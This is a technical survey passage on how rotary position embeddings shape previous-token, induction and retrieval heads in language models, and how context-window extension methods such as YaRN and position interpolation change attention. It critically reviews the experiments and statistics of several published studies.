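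The heads at distance 1 give induction heads information about the preceding token. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* tests how much induction depends on the rotation in these distance-1 heads. Each pair's wave has a cosine part, which is the same forwards and backwards, and a sine part, which changes sign when the direction reverses. The experiment removes the sine part from one head at a time. In the toy head with score $\cos(\Delta - 1)$, this would leave $0.54\cos\Delta$, which peaks at the current token instead of the previous one.

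In all three models tested, removing the sine part did the most damage in the strongest or second-strongest previous-token head. It raised the model's loss on repeated random tokens, where a higher loss means worse prediction, from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For 92 to 99 percent of heads, the removal made almost no difference. These included most of the other strong previous-token heads, perhaps because they can compensate for one another. So identifying a head as a previous-token head doesn't by itself show that induction depends on it.

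### Testing one frequency at a time

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define the two kinds of behaviour by what happens when the earlier tokens' key vectors are shuffled among their positions. A head behaves positionally on a text if every position keeps its score, and symbolically (their term for content matching) if every score moves with its key. They prove that a head can do both only if it scores all the earlier tokens equally. More precisely, the variance of the scores can't exceed the sum of the head's mean squared departures from purely positional and purely symbolic behaviour.

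They measured this in real models with a prompt of 256 statements, such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. They swapped blocks of the prompt and checked whether the average attention to each block stayed in place or moved with the text. In Gemma-2-2b-it, early heads were mostly positional and later ones mostly symbolic. They then calculated the attention that each rotary pair would produce alone. Slow pairs behaved symbolically, while moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. The fastest pairs often scored high on both the positional and symbolic measures, which by their theorem means nearly uniform attention. They found the same connection between frequency and behaviour in Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models.

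This seems to conflict with the finding that previous-token heads in Gemma 7B use the fastest pairs, but the conflict may come from the method. The fastest wave, which repeats every 6.3 tokens, can't pick out one token alone. The test also averages attention over each block, so if a block is one statement of about six tokens, the fastest wave's crests and troughs largely cancel. A pair could therefore look uniform in this test and still be important to a previous-token head.

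A head's behaviour also depended on the text. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question concerned the first statement, and the balance gradually reversed as the target moved towards the last statement. A label given to a head based on a short prompt with the answer near the end may therefore not describe that head when the answer is far away, even in a model whose context window has not been extended.

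Urrutia and colleagues also trained one-head transformers with a single rotary pair and varied its speed. In the first task, the model reads a list of symbols followed by a number $j$ and has to return the symbol at position $j$. This requires fairly fast rotation, but no more than one full turn over the text, since otherwise two positions look alike. In the second task, the model has to find a given symbol and return the number attached to it, which works only with slow rotation. Rotation that was too slow for the first task reduced accuracy most when the answer was in the middle of the text, while rotation that was too fast for the second reduced it most near the ends.

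The upper limit in the first task falls as the text gets longer, so a head that locates positions across a whole text needs slower rotation in a longer window. Position interpolation provides this. A previous-token head needs the same fast rotation at any length, so position interpolation could damage it while helping the first kind of head.

In a third task, the symbol occurs more than once and the model has to return the number attached to its last occurrence. A head with only one rotary pair couldn't learn this, but a head with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair could, as long as the rotating pair didn't turn too fast. The unrotated pair can match every occurrence of the symbol, and the rotating pair can favour the most recent one. Finding the latest value of a variable in a program requires the same combination.

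### What the slow pairs carry

Some heads in full-sized models also combine the two. In Gemma 7B, one head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token of the text. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, the fast pairs detect that the apostrophe is adjacent, while a band of slow pairs keeps attention on the first token the rest of the time. Position interpolation would disturb the detection of an adjacent apostrophe much more than the attention to the first token.

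If slow pairs suit content matching because they barely rotate, a model should do just as well when they don't rotate at all. The Gemma researchers tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with a window of 8,000 tokens, leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated in one of them. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE, and on a set of instruction data the two were practically equal. Leaving three quarters of the pairs unrotated raised the Wikipedia figure to 4.530, and removing rotation entirely raised it to 4.859. The improvement from leaving the slowest quarter unrotated is too small to be meaningful, but the model evidently didn't need those pairs to rotate.

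*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* tests the slow pairs of retrieval heads. The researcher hid a passphrase of five random characters in text from old books and asked each model for it. A head counted as a retrieval head if its most attended token fell within the hidden sentence in more than 10 percent of cases. Switching off all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B lowered recall from 100 percent to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off 58 retrieval heads lowered recall to 58 percent.

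The next experiment left the heads on but set some coordinates of their queries to zero. In the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2, on texts of 4,096 tokens, recall fell as follows:

| Coordinates zeroed, out of 128 | Recall, slowest coordinates zeroed | Recall, random coordinates zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |
| 64 | 7% | 37.5% |

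Zeroing the 16 fastest coordinates did no harm, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads of the same layers. The paper concludes that retrieval depends on the long-range position information in the slow pairs. But zeroing a pair removes its content as well as its rotation, and the small size of the rotations suggests that retrieval depends on the content. OLMo-2 has a RoPE base of 500,000, so even the fastest of the 16 slowest pairs turns by only about 12 degrees over 4,096 tokens, which carries very little information about a token's position.

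An experiment on a similar model supports this reading. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, removed only the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs in Llama-3-8B, without retraining it, and its perplexity stayed at 2.29. Llama-3-8B has the same RoPE base and head dimension as OLMo-2, so these are the same 16 pairs. The experiment measured perplexity, not recall, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But if retrieval heads do use these pairs for content, slowing them further should do no harm.

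The dependence on slow pairs also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The size of the effect is hard to compare across models because it depends on how retrieval heads are identified and grows with the share of them altered. A stricter test identifies these heads by their attention while the model writes the answer. In Qwen, the original test had also picked out only 22 percent of the heads that the stricter test selected. In Mistral, zeroing the slow pairs of supposedly unrelated heads also destroyed recall when the researcher used the original test, but not with the stricter one. One person carried out the study, mostly on texts of 4,096 tokens or fewer, and nobody has independently replicated it.

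### Retrieval heads and the RoPE base

The same study examined whether a higher RoPE base leaves a model with fewer retrieval heads. It found 42 retrieval heads in LLaMA-2-7B, which has a base of 10,000. LLaMA-3.1-8B had 47 and OLMo-2-7B had 87, both with a base of 500,000. Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of 1 million, had 59, though it has fewer heads in total (784).

A higher base doesn't rule out retrieval heads, but the comparison doesn't show what raising the base in one model would do, because the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and, in some cases, attention design. Training alone raised the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 from about 100 to between 300 and 449 over a single run, with the base unchanged. The finished model had only 87 in the main comparison, which suggests that the counts depend heavily on the test settings.

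### A frequency band that persists after extension

Oka and colleagues compared models before and after extension, but they measured vector lengths rather than head roles. For each head, they found the rotary pair with the longest vector in the key at each token, then took the pair that was longest most often over a text of 4,096 tokens. They averaged these pairs' numbers over all heads and layers to get what they call the band index.

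The index changed little when the context window was extended. In Llama-2-7B it fell from 53.5 to 51.9 after YaRN extended the window from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 43.4 to 40.5 in the extended Llama-3.1 version. In Phi-3 Small it rose from 36.7 to 39.3 after LongRoPE, a method that searches for a suitable slowdown for each pair. In small models trained from scratch, the band also appeared early and stayed in place for the rest of training.

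They explain its location by asking which rotation speed $\omega$ makes $\cos(m\omega)$ vary most over the positions $m$ in a training window of $L$ tokens. With $x = \omega L$, the variance is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \left(\frac{\sin x}{x}\right)^2$$

which is largest at $x \approx 3.66$, or 0.58 of a full turn. For Llama 2 this predicts a band at pair 49, a little below the measured 53.5. The argument assumes that training favours the pair that varies most with position, which sits awkwardly with the evidence that models use slow pairs for content. It does predict the location fairly well in the models they tested.

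The persistence of the band is weak evidence that heads keep their roles. Rotation doesn't change an arrow's length, so rescaling can't directly move the band. Only changes in the weights or in a head's inputs can move it, and YaRN requires little training. The same pair can also turn much more slowly after the extension. Pair 53 of Llama 2 took about 13,000 tokens to make a full turn before the extension and takes about 206,000 after it. A head that used this pair to favour recent matches would have lost most of that preference, but the band index would be unchanged.

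The index could also miss changes in positional heads. It records only the strongest pair, and its average over all heads could stay constant if individual heads changed in opposite directions. A previous-token head can even change its preferred distance through a new starting angle alone, with all arrow lengths unchanged.

Another of their tests may show a change after YaRN, but the result is hard to interpret. Removing the rotation from the slowest tenth of the pairs raised the original Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 2.54 to 2.58, but raised the extended model's from 2.81 to 5.08. The removal should affect the extended model less, since YaRN has already slowed these pairs so much that none turns by more than about 4 degrees over the 4,096 tokens of the test. Some YaRN software applies the sharpening factor together with the rotation, so removing the rotation may also have removed the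 sharpening. If so, the test didn't isolate the effect of the rotation.

### The prediction for YaRN and position interpolation

The evidence that YaRN does not disrupt previous-token heads is fairly strong, but indirect. Studies using different methods link these heads to fast pairs, which YaRN does not change. The heads may also use medium pairs, but slowing those has little effect when tokens are only one position apart.

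YaRN may disrupt positional heads that look further back. With its usual settings, it leaves a rotary pair unchanged only if the pair's wavelength is shorter than 1/32 of the original window, which is 128 tokens for Llama 2 and 1,024 for a model with an original window of 32,768. A head that attends 500 tokens back needs some pairs with longer wavelengths to distinguish that distance from the others at which its fast pairs peak. In Llama 2, YaRN would stretch those longer wavelengths but leave the fast pairs unchanged, so the head might attend at the wrong distance or at several distances. In the model with the longer window, the same head could keep working largely as before.

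The sine-part experiment in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* suggests how much immediate damage position interpolation does. At distance 1, the sine part of the fastest pair is $\sin 1 \approx 0.84$, and position interpolation by a factor of 32 shrinks it to 0.03. At short distances, then, rescaling does to every head almost what the experiment did to one head, which multiplied the loss on repeated tokens by between two and four. This supports the prediction that position interpolation disrupts induction until the model is trained further.

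The damage is much less certain to last, because models can learn to do without fast rotation. The Gemma researchers also trained a model with its *fastest* quarter of pairs unrotated, so no pair turned by more than about 0.1 radians per token. Position interpolation by a factor of 10 would leave the same top speed. This model's perplexity was 4.459 on Wikipedia text, slightly better than with ordinary RoPE, and 6.468 on the instruction data, slightly worse than the 6.443 with ordinary RoPE. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, small two-layer models that had to learn without the sine part took about 1.4 times as long to develop induction but ended up just as good at it. Their previous-token heads found the preceding token in a different way.

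All of these models learned under the restriction from the start, whereas a model extended by position interpolation has to replace heads it already relies on, often in far fewer training steps. Even if it succeeds, a different head may end up attending to the previous token.

None of these studies scored induction heads or previous-token heads in the same model before and after extension. In the closest test, a small one, Oka and colleagues trained a model with a RoPE base of 512 and ran it with a base of 1,024. The attention maps of its positional heads, drawn for 20 tokens, looked much the same with both bases. But doubling the base slows even the slowest pair only about twofold, and the test didn't use YaRN or position interpolation. A direct comparison would need little more than running Olsson and colleagues' repeated random tokens through Llama-2-7B and its public 64,000-token YaRN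 version, and scoring every head in both.

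## Attention patterns and hidden states before and after extension

To look for changes without knowing any head's role, researchers can give a model the same text before and after extension and compare where its heads attend. One of the first such studies averaged over all the heads.

### Average attention in Llama-2-7B

In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made three extended versions of Llama-2-7B. One used position interpolation and one used YaRN, both with an extension factor of 16, and the third used NTK-aware scaling with a RoPE base of 1 million. They fine-tuned each version only on texts of the original context length. They recorded attention on ten texts of 2,048 tokens and ten of 8,192, and averaged it over heads, layers and texts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ,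 between each version's average attention and a reference model's.

| Text length and reference model | Position interpolation | YaRN | NTK-aware scaling | Unscaled RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, original Llama-2 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 8,192 tokens, Llama-3 | 2.29 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 2.57 |

On the short texts, YaRN and NTK-aware scaling hardly changed average attention, while position interpolation changed it more than 20 times as much. This fits the prediction that position interpolation disrupts short-range heads, and suggests that fine-tuning had not fully repaired them. Zhong and colleagues also plotted average attention at 8,192 tokens. It fluctuates with unscaled RoPE, but in the three extended versions it looks like the original model's attention on short texts. The researchers conclude that extension maintains the original attention patterns.

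The numbers in the table need a scale, which the paper doesn't give. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i + Q_i}{2}$$

Since $M_i$ is at least half of $P_i$ and half of $Q_i$, none of the logarithms can exceed 1, so the divergence can't exceed 1 bit (or 0.69 with natural logarithms). Five of the seven non-zero values in the table are larger than that. Perhaps the researchers multiplied the values by a constant or summed them over many positions. The values in a row are still comparable if they share a scale, but one can't tell whether 1.29 is a large or small change.

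### What the average hides

Suppose one head puts 90 percent of its attention on the previous token and 10 percent on the first token of the text, and another head does the reverse. If the two swap roles during extension, their original labels are wrong, but their average attention pattern doesn't change.

Even without a swap, a change in one head barely affects the average. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a head that moves all its attention from the previous token to the first shifts the average by about a tenth of a percentage point at each of the two positions. If the average was 5 percent on the previous token and 50 percent on the first, the divergence is about four millionths of a bit. But *AdaRoPE* reports that long-context performance depended on the scaling parameters of a small set of heads.

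Averaging over texts also hides changes in content-matching heads. The token such a head matches is at a different position in each text, so its average attention is spread smoothly over positions. If the head began attending to the wrong tokens, its average could look much the same.

Zhong and colleagues report collecting 10,240 attention distributions, which is ten texts times 1,024 heads. They apparently had the data to compare each head before and after extension, but they report only the divergence between averages.

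Another problem with the Llama-3 comparison is that Meta trained Llama-3 separately rather than by extending Llama-2. The two models had different training data and use different tokenizers, so they split the same document into different tokens. NTK-aware scaling lowers the divergence between them from 2.57 to 1.68. But unscaled Llama-2 breaks down at 8,192 tokens, and almost any working model might resemble Llama-3 more closely than a broken one does. Interpreting the remaining 1.68 would require knowing the divergence between Llama-2 and Llama-3 on short texts, where both work normally.

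### Comparing each head with itself

In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to a direct test. They raised the RoPE base of Llama-3-8B, ran the model on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens (its original window), and compared each head's attention with that of the same head in the original model. They repeated the comparison after training the model on 1 billion tokens of long text. They also tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Gradient AI had extended to 262,000 tokens. They compared attention using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.

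| New window | New RoPE base | Hidden-state similarity before training | After training | Attention divergence before training (× 10⁻⁵) | After training (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 | 3.51 | 1.51 |
| 128,000 | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 | 6.74 | 1.68 |
| 262,000 | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8.75 | 2.50 |

Training removed 57 to 75 percent of the attention divergence caused by the new base. Two heads that swapped roles would both count as changed. But the table averages over heads, so the remaining divergence could be a slight change in all of them or a complete change in a few.

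The absolute numbers again seem too small. A divergence of $8.75 \times 10^{-5}$ would mean that a head with 90 percent of its attention on one token had changed that share by less than half a percentage point, which seems too little for a model whose hidden states had changed so much. The software may also have averaged over the 8,192 positions a head can attend to. In that case, the divergences before training would be 0.29, 0.55 and 0.72, which are substantial.

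The changes seem to matter for performance. Among extended models, those whose hidden states stayed closer to the original kept more of their score on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. In a separate run with a 32,000-token context, short-text scores mostly recovered within the first 32 training steps, or about 67 million tokens, then slowly fell as training continued, which Dong and colleagues attribute to forgetting. They didn't track attention during the run, so it isn't clear whether heads also return towards their old patterns and then drift away.

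*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison of individual heads of known type, with YaRN applied without further training. A positional head kept nearly the same average attention, while a content-matching head redistributed its attention among the tokens of a hidden fact. On texts up to twice the original window, the model's perplexity stayed steady, but it was no better at finding distant facts than a model given only the last part of the text.

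Gelberg and colleagues argue that this failure is inevitable, because any rescaling method has to slow the pairs that content matching relies on. This seems to conflict with the calculation in which slower rotation helps a match at long distances, but that calculation assumes that the query and key arrows line up at distance zero. If a head's arrows line up best at a greater distance, slowing the pairs can lower its score there. Two plotted heads are too few to show which case is more common. Gelberg and colleagues' result also applies only to models without long-context training.

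### Attention entropy and failed retrieval

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether their models could find a fact hidden in a long document. For each document length and position of the fact, they measured the attention entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

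With unscaled RoPE, the attention entropy rose from about 3 at 1,000 tokens to about 11 at 63,938 tokens. The maximum at that length is $\ln 63{,}938 \approx 11.07$, so the model was attending almost equally to every token in the document. With NTK-aware scaling, the entropy reached only about 5.6, which is equivalent to attending equally to about 270 tokens, compared with 22 at the shortest length. With YaRN, it was only slightly lower, at about 5.3, even though YaRN sharpens attention. Fine-tuning may have undone some of the sharpening.

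The extended models found the fact more often than the unscaled one, but they failed increasingly as documents got longer. Zhong and colleagues report that these failures often coincided with high attention entropy. This link is partly expected, since longer documents both spread attention more widely (dilution) and make retrieval harder. Stronger evidence for the link is that entropy also tended to be high where the model failed among documents of the same length. It is still unclear whether high entropy causes the failures or results from them, because the researchers measured entropy while the model was writing its answer. A model that has missed the fact writes a different answer, which may change where its heads attend.

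They then tested whether training on longer texts helps. They trained two copies of the version with NTK-aware scaling, one on texts of 4,000 tokens and the other on texts of 32,000, using the same total number of tokens. On documents of 63,938 tokens, the attention entropy fell from about 5.6, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 270 tokens, to 5.3 (200 tokens) in the first copy and 4.5 (90 tokens) in the second. Retrieval improved markedly only in the second copy. Both copies started with the same rotation, so the difference must come from how training on longer texts changed the weights.

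This is good evidence that the length of the training texts changes how heads attend, beyond the effect of rescaling. But the published algorithm uses a single attention distribution for each generated token and doesn't specify how to combine the heads. If it averages them before computing entropy, the entropy would also rise when several sharply focused heads attend to different tokens. The drop from 5.6 to 4.5 might come from retrieval heads separating the target better, or from idle heads returning to the first token.

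### The positional part of a hidden state

A head's attention also depends on the hidden states it reads, and these carry information about position that earlier layers have added. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, a 2024 paper by much the same team as *LongReD*, separated this information from the content. They ran a model on 32,000 texts and averaged the hidden states at each layer $l$ and position $t$:

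$$p_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(i)}_{l,t}, \qquad c^{(i)}_{l,t} = h^{(i)}_{l,t} - p_{l,t}$$

Here $h^{(i)}_{l,t}$ is the hidden state in text $i$. The texts have different tokens at position $t$, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text. The average, $p_{l,t}$, is the positional vector, and subtracting it from the hidden state leaves the content part. The method can't detect positional information that depends on the content, such as a signal that marks the third word of a sentence.

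The main experiments used versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, that the researchers had trained further with a 2,048-token window. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive positional vectors. The vectors of later tokens became distinct over the next several layers, apparently because those tokens attend to the first few.

To test this, Dong and colleagues removed the position-specific part of the first four tokens' value vectors, leaving the average over all positions. In the version with RoPE, perplexity rose from 6.06 to over 1,000. Doing the same to tokens 4 to 256 raised it only to 6.11. Llama-3-8B showed a similar contrast. But removing the *whole* positional vector from the first four tokens raised TinyLlama's perplexity only to 11 or 12, which would be strange if losing positional information were the main problem. The first token is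 also the attention sink, so giving it an ordinary token's average value would make every idle head add something to the hidden state. This alone might explain the jump in perplexity.

Positional vectors also affect attention directly. When the researchers removed them from the queries and keys, the first token's high attention score dropped substantially. In the RoPE version of TinyLlama, attention also fell off less with distance, so a head's preference for nearby tokens doesn't come from RoPE's rotation alone.

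### How extension interpolates positional vectors

Past the original window, the positional vectors move outside the range seen in training. In Llama-3-8B, the average attention to the first tokens was 0.467 within its window of 8,192 tokens. It fell to 0.1 between 8,192 and 12,288 tokens, and to 0.005 between 12,288 and 16,384. These findings are compatible with Wertheimer and colleagues' account that rotation disrupts the attention sink, because abnormal attention in one layer produces abnormal hidden states for the next.

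Dong and colleagues then applied a dynamic form of NTK-aware scaling to TinyLlama, without further training. For each positional vector in the longer text, they looked for the most similar vector from before scaling. They took the last position in the new text that matched the end of the old window and divided it by the length of that window to get an effective interpolation factor. This factor was 2.05 at twice the original length and 3.75 at four times. The token at position 4,000 of a 4,096-token text therefore has roughly the positional vector that a token near position 1,950 had before scaling.

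At twice the original length, the vectors matched the old ones very closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and perplexity stayed at its usual level. At four times the length, the similarity was 0.96 and perplexity rose by 0.76. The researchers suspect that imperfect interpolation is a major reason for the worse predictions.

Extension also seems to require some change in the hidden states. In *LongReD*, Dong and colleagues trained extended Llama-3-8B models to reproduce some of the original model's hidden states on short texts while also learning from long ones. With short texts of 1,024 tokens, this nearly restored the average short-text score (54.85, compared with 55.16 originally and 51.00 after ordinary long-text training), and the score on the long-context benchmark RULER was 84.98. With texts of 8,192 tokens, the RULER score fell to 75.54. Dong and colleagues suggest that matching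 the old states over the whole original window destroys positional information that the extended model needs. The interpolation results make this plausible, because the original model's positional vectors at 8,000 tokens belong to the end of a text, while in the extended model that position is near the beginning.

### One model after training at 2,048 and at 128,000 tokens

*Short Data, Long Context* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of a single model at two stages of training. The model had 1.1 billion parameters and learned by imitating the output probabilities of Llama 4 Scout, a much larger Meta model. The first stage used 100 billion tokens, a 2,048-token window and a RoPE base of 10,000. The second used 10 billion tokens, a 128,000-token window and a RoPE base of 500,000.

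The researchers repeated a 2,048-token text 64 times to fill the longer window. They took the last ordinary token of each copy, which has the same content every time, and measured the distance between its query vectors in the two versions of the model, by coordinate and by position.

The changes varied widely between groups of coordinates and were largest in the slow rotary pairs. The distances did not noticeably increase towards the end of the long text. The paper shows the sizes of the changes only in plots, so it gives no percentage change for the queries. Huber and colleagues conclude that long-context training refines the pairs that encode long distances and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

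The slow pairs changed most, as one would expect, since raising the base slowed them most, by a factor of up to 44. But the Gemma researchers found that queries and keys also tend to have longer arrows in slow pairs, so these pairs would show the largest distances even if every pair changed by 5 percent. The paper also doesn't specify whether these queries were recorded before or after rotation. If they were recorded after, the distances would include the effect of the new base even if the weights had stayed the same.

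The design may partly explain why the distance does not change with position. In the first layer, an unrotated query depends only on the token, which is the same in all 64 copies, so the distance must be the same too. The distance would also be the same in later layers if the model kept its training mask, which stopped documents from attending to each other. Each copy would then be a separate short text, and RoPE depends only on relative positions within it.

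The second stage also used no long documents, which is unusual. Half of the texts had fewer than about 470 words, and the developers packed many of them into each training sequence. Any changes in the queries therefore happened without the heads ever having to find a fact 100,000 tokens back during training. There is also no version trained for another 10 billion tokens at the original length, so the effect of the longer window can't be separated from that of more training. The comparison of queries used a single text and combined all 20 heads in a layer, so a large change in the slow pairs could come from a few heads.

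### The same weights with different inputs

The positional vectors show how a head can behave differently after extension even if its own weights haven't changed. Leaving aside the normalisation that models apply before each attention layer, one can write the hidden state at position $m$ as $p_m + c_m$ and combine the head's query matrix, the rotation for distance $\Delta = m - n$ and the key matrix into a single matrix $A_\Delta$. The score, before the division by $\sqrt{d}$, then has four parts:

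$$s(m,n) = p_m^\top A_\Delta\, p_n + p_m^\top A_\Delta\, c_n + c_m^\top A_\Delta\, p_n + c_m^\top A_\Delta\, c_n$$

Rescaling changes $A_\Delta$, as the algebra of the scaling methods describes. It also changes the positional vectors in every layer after the first, because earlier heads attend differently. A head that learned to activate near the end of the original window by responding to $p_m$ would activate near the end of the new one.

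Previous-token heads should be less sensitive to this, because neighbouring tokens have nearly the same positional vector through most of a long text. An induction head depends mainly on the content part $c_n$, which holds what the previous-token head copied into it.

In their 2024 paper on positional vectors, Dong and colleagues changed the inputs to the attention heads in a model's later layers without changing any weights. They used a version of TinyLlama with no position encoding, so there was no rotation to rescale. On books, its perplexity was 11.92 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096. After the fourth layer, they replaced the positional vectors of all but the first four tokens with slightly enlarged vectors interpolated from the original window. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell to 15.58. The method worked less well at 8,192 tokens, where perplexity was 73.79, and the experiment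 didn't measure individual heads.

Training then changes the weights as well. In one *LongReD* experiment, Dong and colleagues trained only the attention blocks of Llama-3-8B and froze the feed-forward blocks, the other main part of each layer. This model scored 85.86 on RULER, compared with 82.80 when they trained all the weights, so changing the attention weights can be enough to adapt the model. Each head's inputs still change here, because the heads in earlier layers have changed. Freezing the attention weights during extension tests whether changing only the other weights can also be enough.

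A researcher could test whether a head's attention changed because of its own weights or the hidden states it receives by running its old and new weights on hidden states from both the original and extended models. The test would use a text that fits the original window and keep the rotation fixed. If the old weights produce the new attention pattern when given the new hidden states, the cause is in the earlier layers. The averaged attention of Llama-2 and the two sets of hidden-state comparisons can't distinguish between these causes.

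## Retrieval heads in Llama-2 before and after extension to 80K tokens

In the first version of their paper, from April 2024, Wu and colleagues claim that after continued pretraining on longer texts "it is still the same set of heads" that retrieves information. As evidence, they compare scores for every head in Llama-2-7B, which originally has a 4,096-token window, with scores for every head in a version extended to 80,000 tokens.

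### Scoring a head

The scores come from the hidden-sentence test. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the position it attends to most is that same token inside the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran 600 tests per model, using three combinations of question, sentence and surrounding text, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions for the sentence. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score across the tests was above 0.1.

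A head could reach that average by copying the whole sentence in one test out of ten, or by copying one token out of ten in every test. To tell these cases apart, they also recorded how often a head copied at least one token. In the extended Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K, another long-context model. The other retrieval heads responded only to some sentences, or only to part of one, such as "in Dolores Park".

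Between 3 and 6 percent of heads passed the threshold in each model, while 45 to 73 percent never copied anything. The extended Llama-2-7B had about 33 retrieval heads out of 1,024, and their strengths varied widely. The paper's code (nightdessert, *Retrieval Head*, GitHub, 2024) includes a list of the ten strongest. The top three score 0.94, 0.92 and 0.80, and the tenth scores 0.40.

The cut-off of 0.1 doesn't suit every model. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept it for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but lowered it to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and two Olmo-3 models after pilot experiments. The number of retrieval heads in a model therefore depends partly on the chosen cut-off, and a change in that number after extension could mean only that some heads scoring near the cut-off crossed it.

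### One pair of models

Wu and colleagues compared three base models with later versions by correlating the scores of heads at the same place in the network:

| Base model | Later version | Change | Correlation of head scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-80K | Longer context window | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Training for chat | 0.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1 | Conversion to a mixture of experts | 0.91 |

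Only the Llama-2 pair tests extension. The other two pairs test chat training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and conversion to a mixture of experts, which replaces each feed-forward block with several, of which the model uses a few for each token. (The researchers presume that Mixtral came from a Mistral model in this way.) These two comparisons suggest that further training doesn't usually reassign retrieval to other heads. That is relevant because extension also involves further training, but they can't show how heads respond to a new rotation or to much longer texts. The Llama-2 pair also has the lowest correlation of the three, although with only one pair of each kind, the difference may mean nothing.

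The paper lists two more extended families, but gives no before-and-after correlation for either. One pairs Yi-6B with Yi-6B-200K, and the other includes a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 extended to about 64,000 tokens. The abstract of the first version still makes the claim for extensions "to 32-128K", a range that the 2025 conference version leaves out.

Correlations between models from different families were all close to zero, from −0.022 to 0.044. They are a weak baseline for judging the correlation of 0.84, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama-2 has no particular counterpart at the same position in Mistral, so two separately trained models would give a correlation near zero even if both retrieved facts in exactly the same way.

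A more useful baseline would be the correlation between two rounds of tests on the *same* model with different hidden sentences. If that were 0.99, then 0.84 would reflect a real change in the heads, but if it were 0.85, there would be hardly any change to explain. Wu and colleagues don't report this figure, but they do show that the ranking of the strongest heads settles as the tests accumulate, and that using 100 hidden sentences instead of 10 didn't change the results for Mistral 7B. Test noise is therefore probably small, at least for the strongest heads, and some of the gap between 0.84 and 1 probably reflects a real change.

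### Ablation after extension only

The researchers masked, or switched off, these heads and repeated the hidden-sentence test on texts of up to 100,000 tokens. The extended Llama-2-7B scored 63.6 percent with its top 20 retrieval heads masked and 94.7 percent with 20 random heads masked. Masking the top 50 heads brought every model below 50 percent, but only about 33 heads in this model meet the paper's threshold for a retrieval head, so about a third of the 50 were not retrieval heads by that definition.

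Answers missing part of the hidden sentence typically began to appear once the researchers had masked the heads that scored above 0.4. The extended Llama-2-7B has only about nine such heads.

Retrieval heads also matter for more than repeating a sentence. The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions about recent news articles, whose content the model could not have memorised. Its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was between 55 and 57 with no heads or random heads masked, but fell to 47.5 with the top 50 retrieval heads masked and 32.3 with the top 100 masked. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 45.1 to 2.0 percent when the model reasoned step by step, because it misread quantities in the question or invented new ones.

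The researchers masked heads only in models that could already handle long texts, not in the original Llama-2-7B. The experiments therefore show that retrieval depends on these heads after extension, but not that it depended on them as much before. Masking the same 20 heads in the original and extended models, on texts short enough for both, would have tested this.

### A 4,096-token model in a 50,000-token test

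The test lengths run to 50,000 tokens, about twelve times the original window of Llama-2-7B. Neither version of the paper explains how the researchers scored the original model at such lengths, even though it stops working properly well before 50,000 tokens without rescaling. If the 20 lengths were evenly spaced, only the two shortest, 1,000 and about 3,600 tokens, fit in that window.

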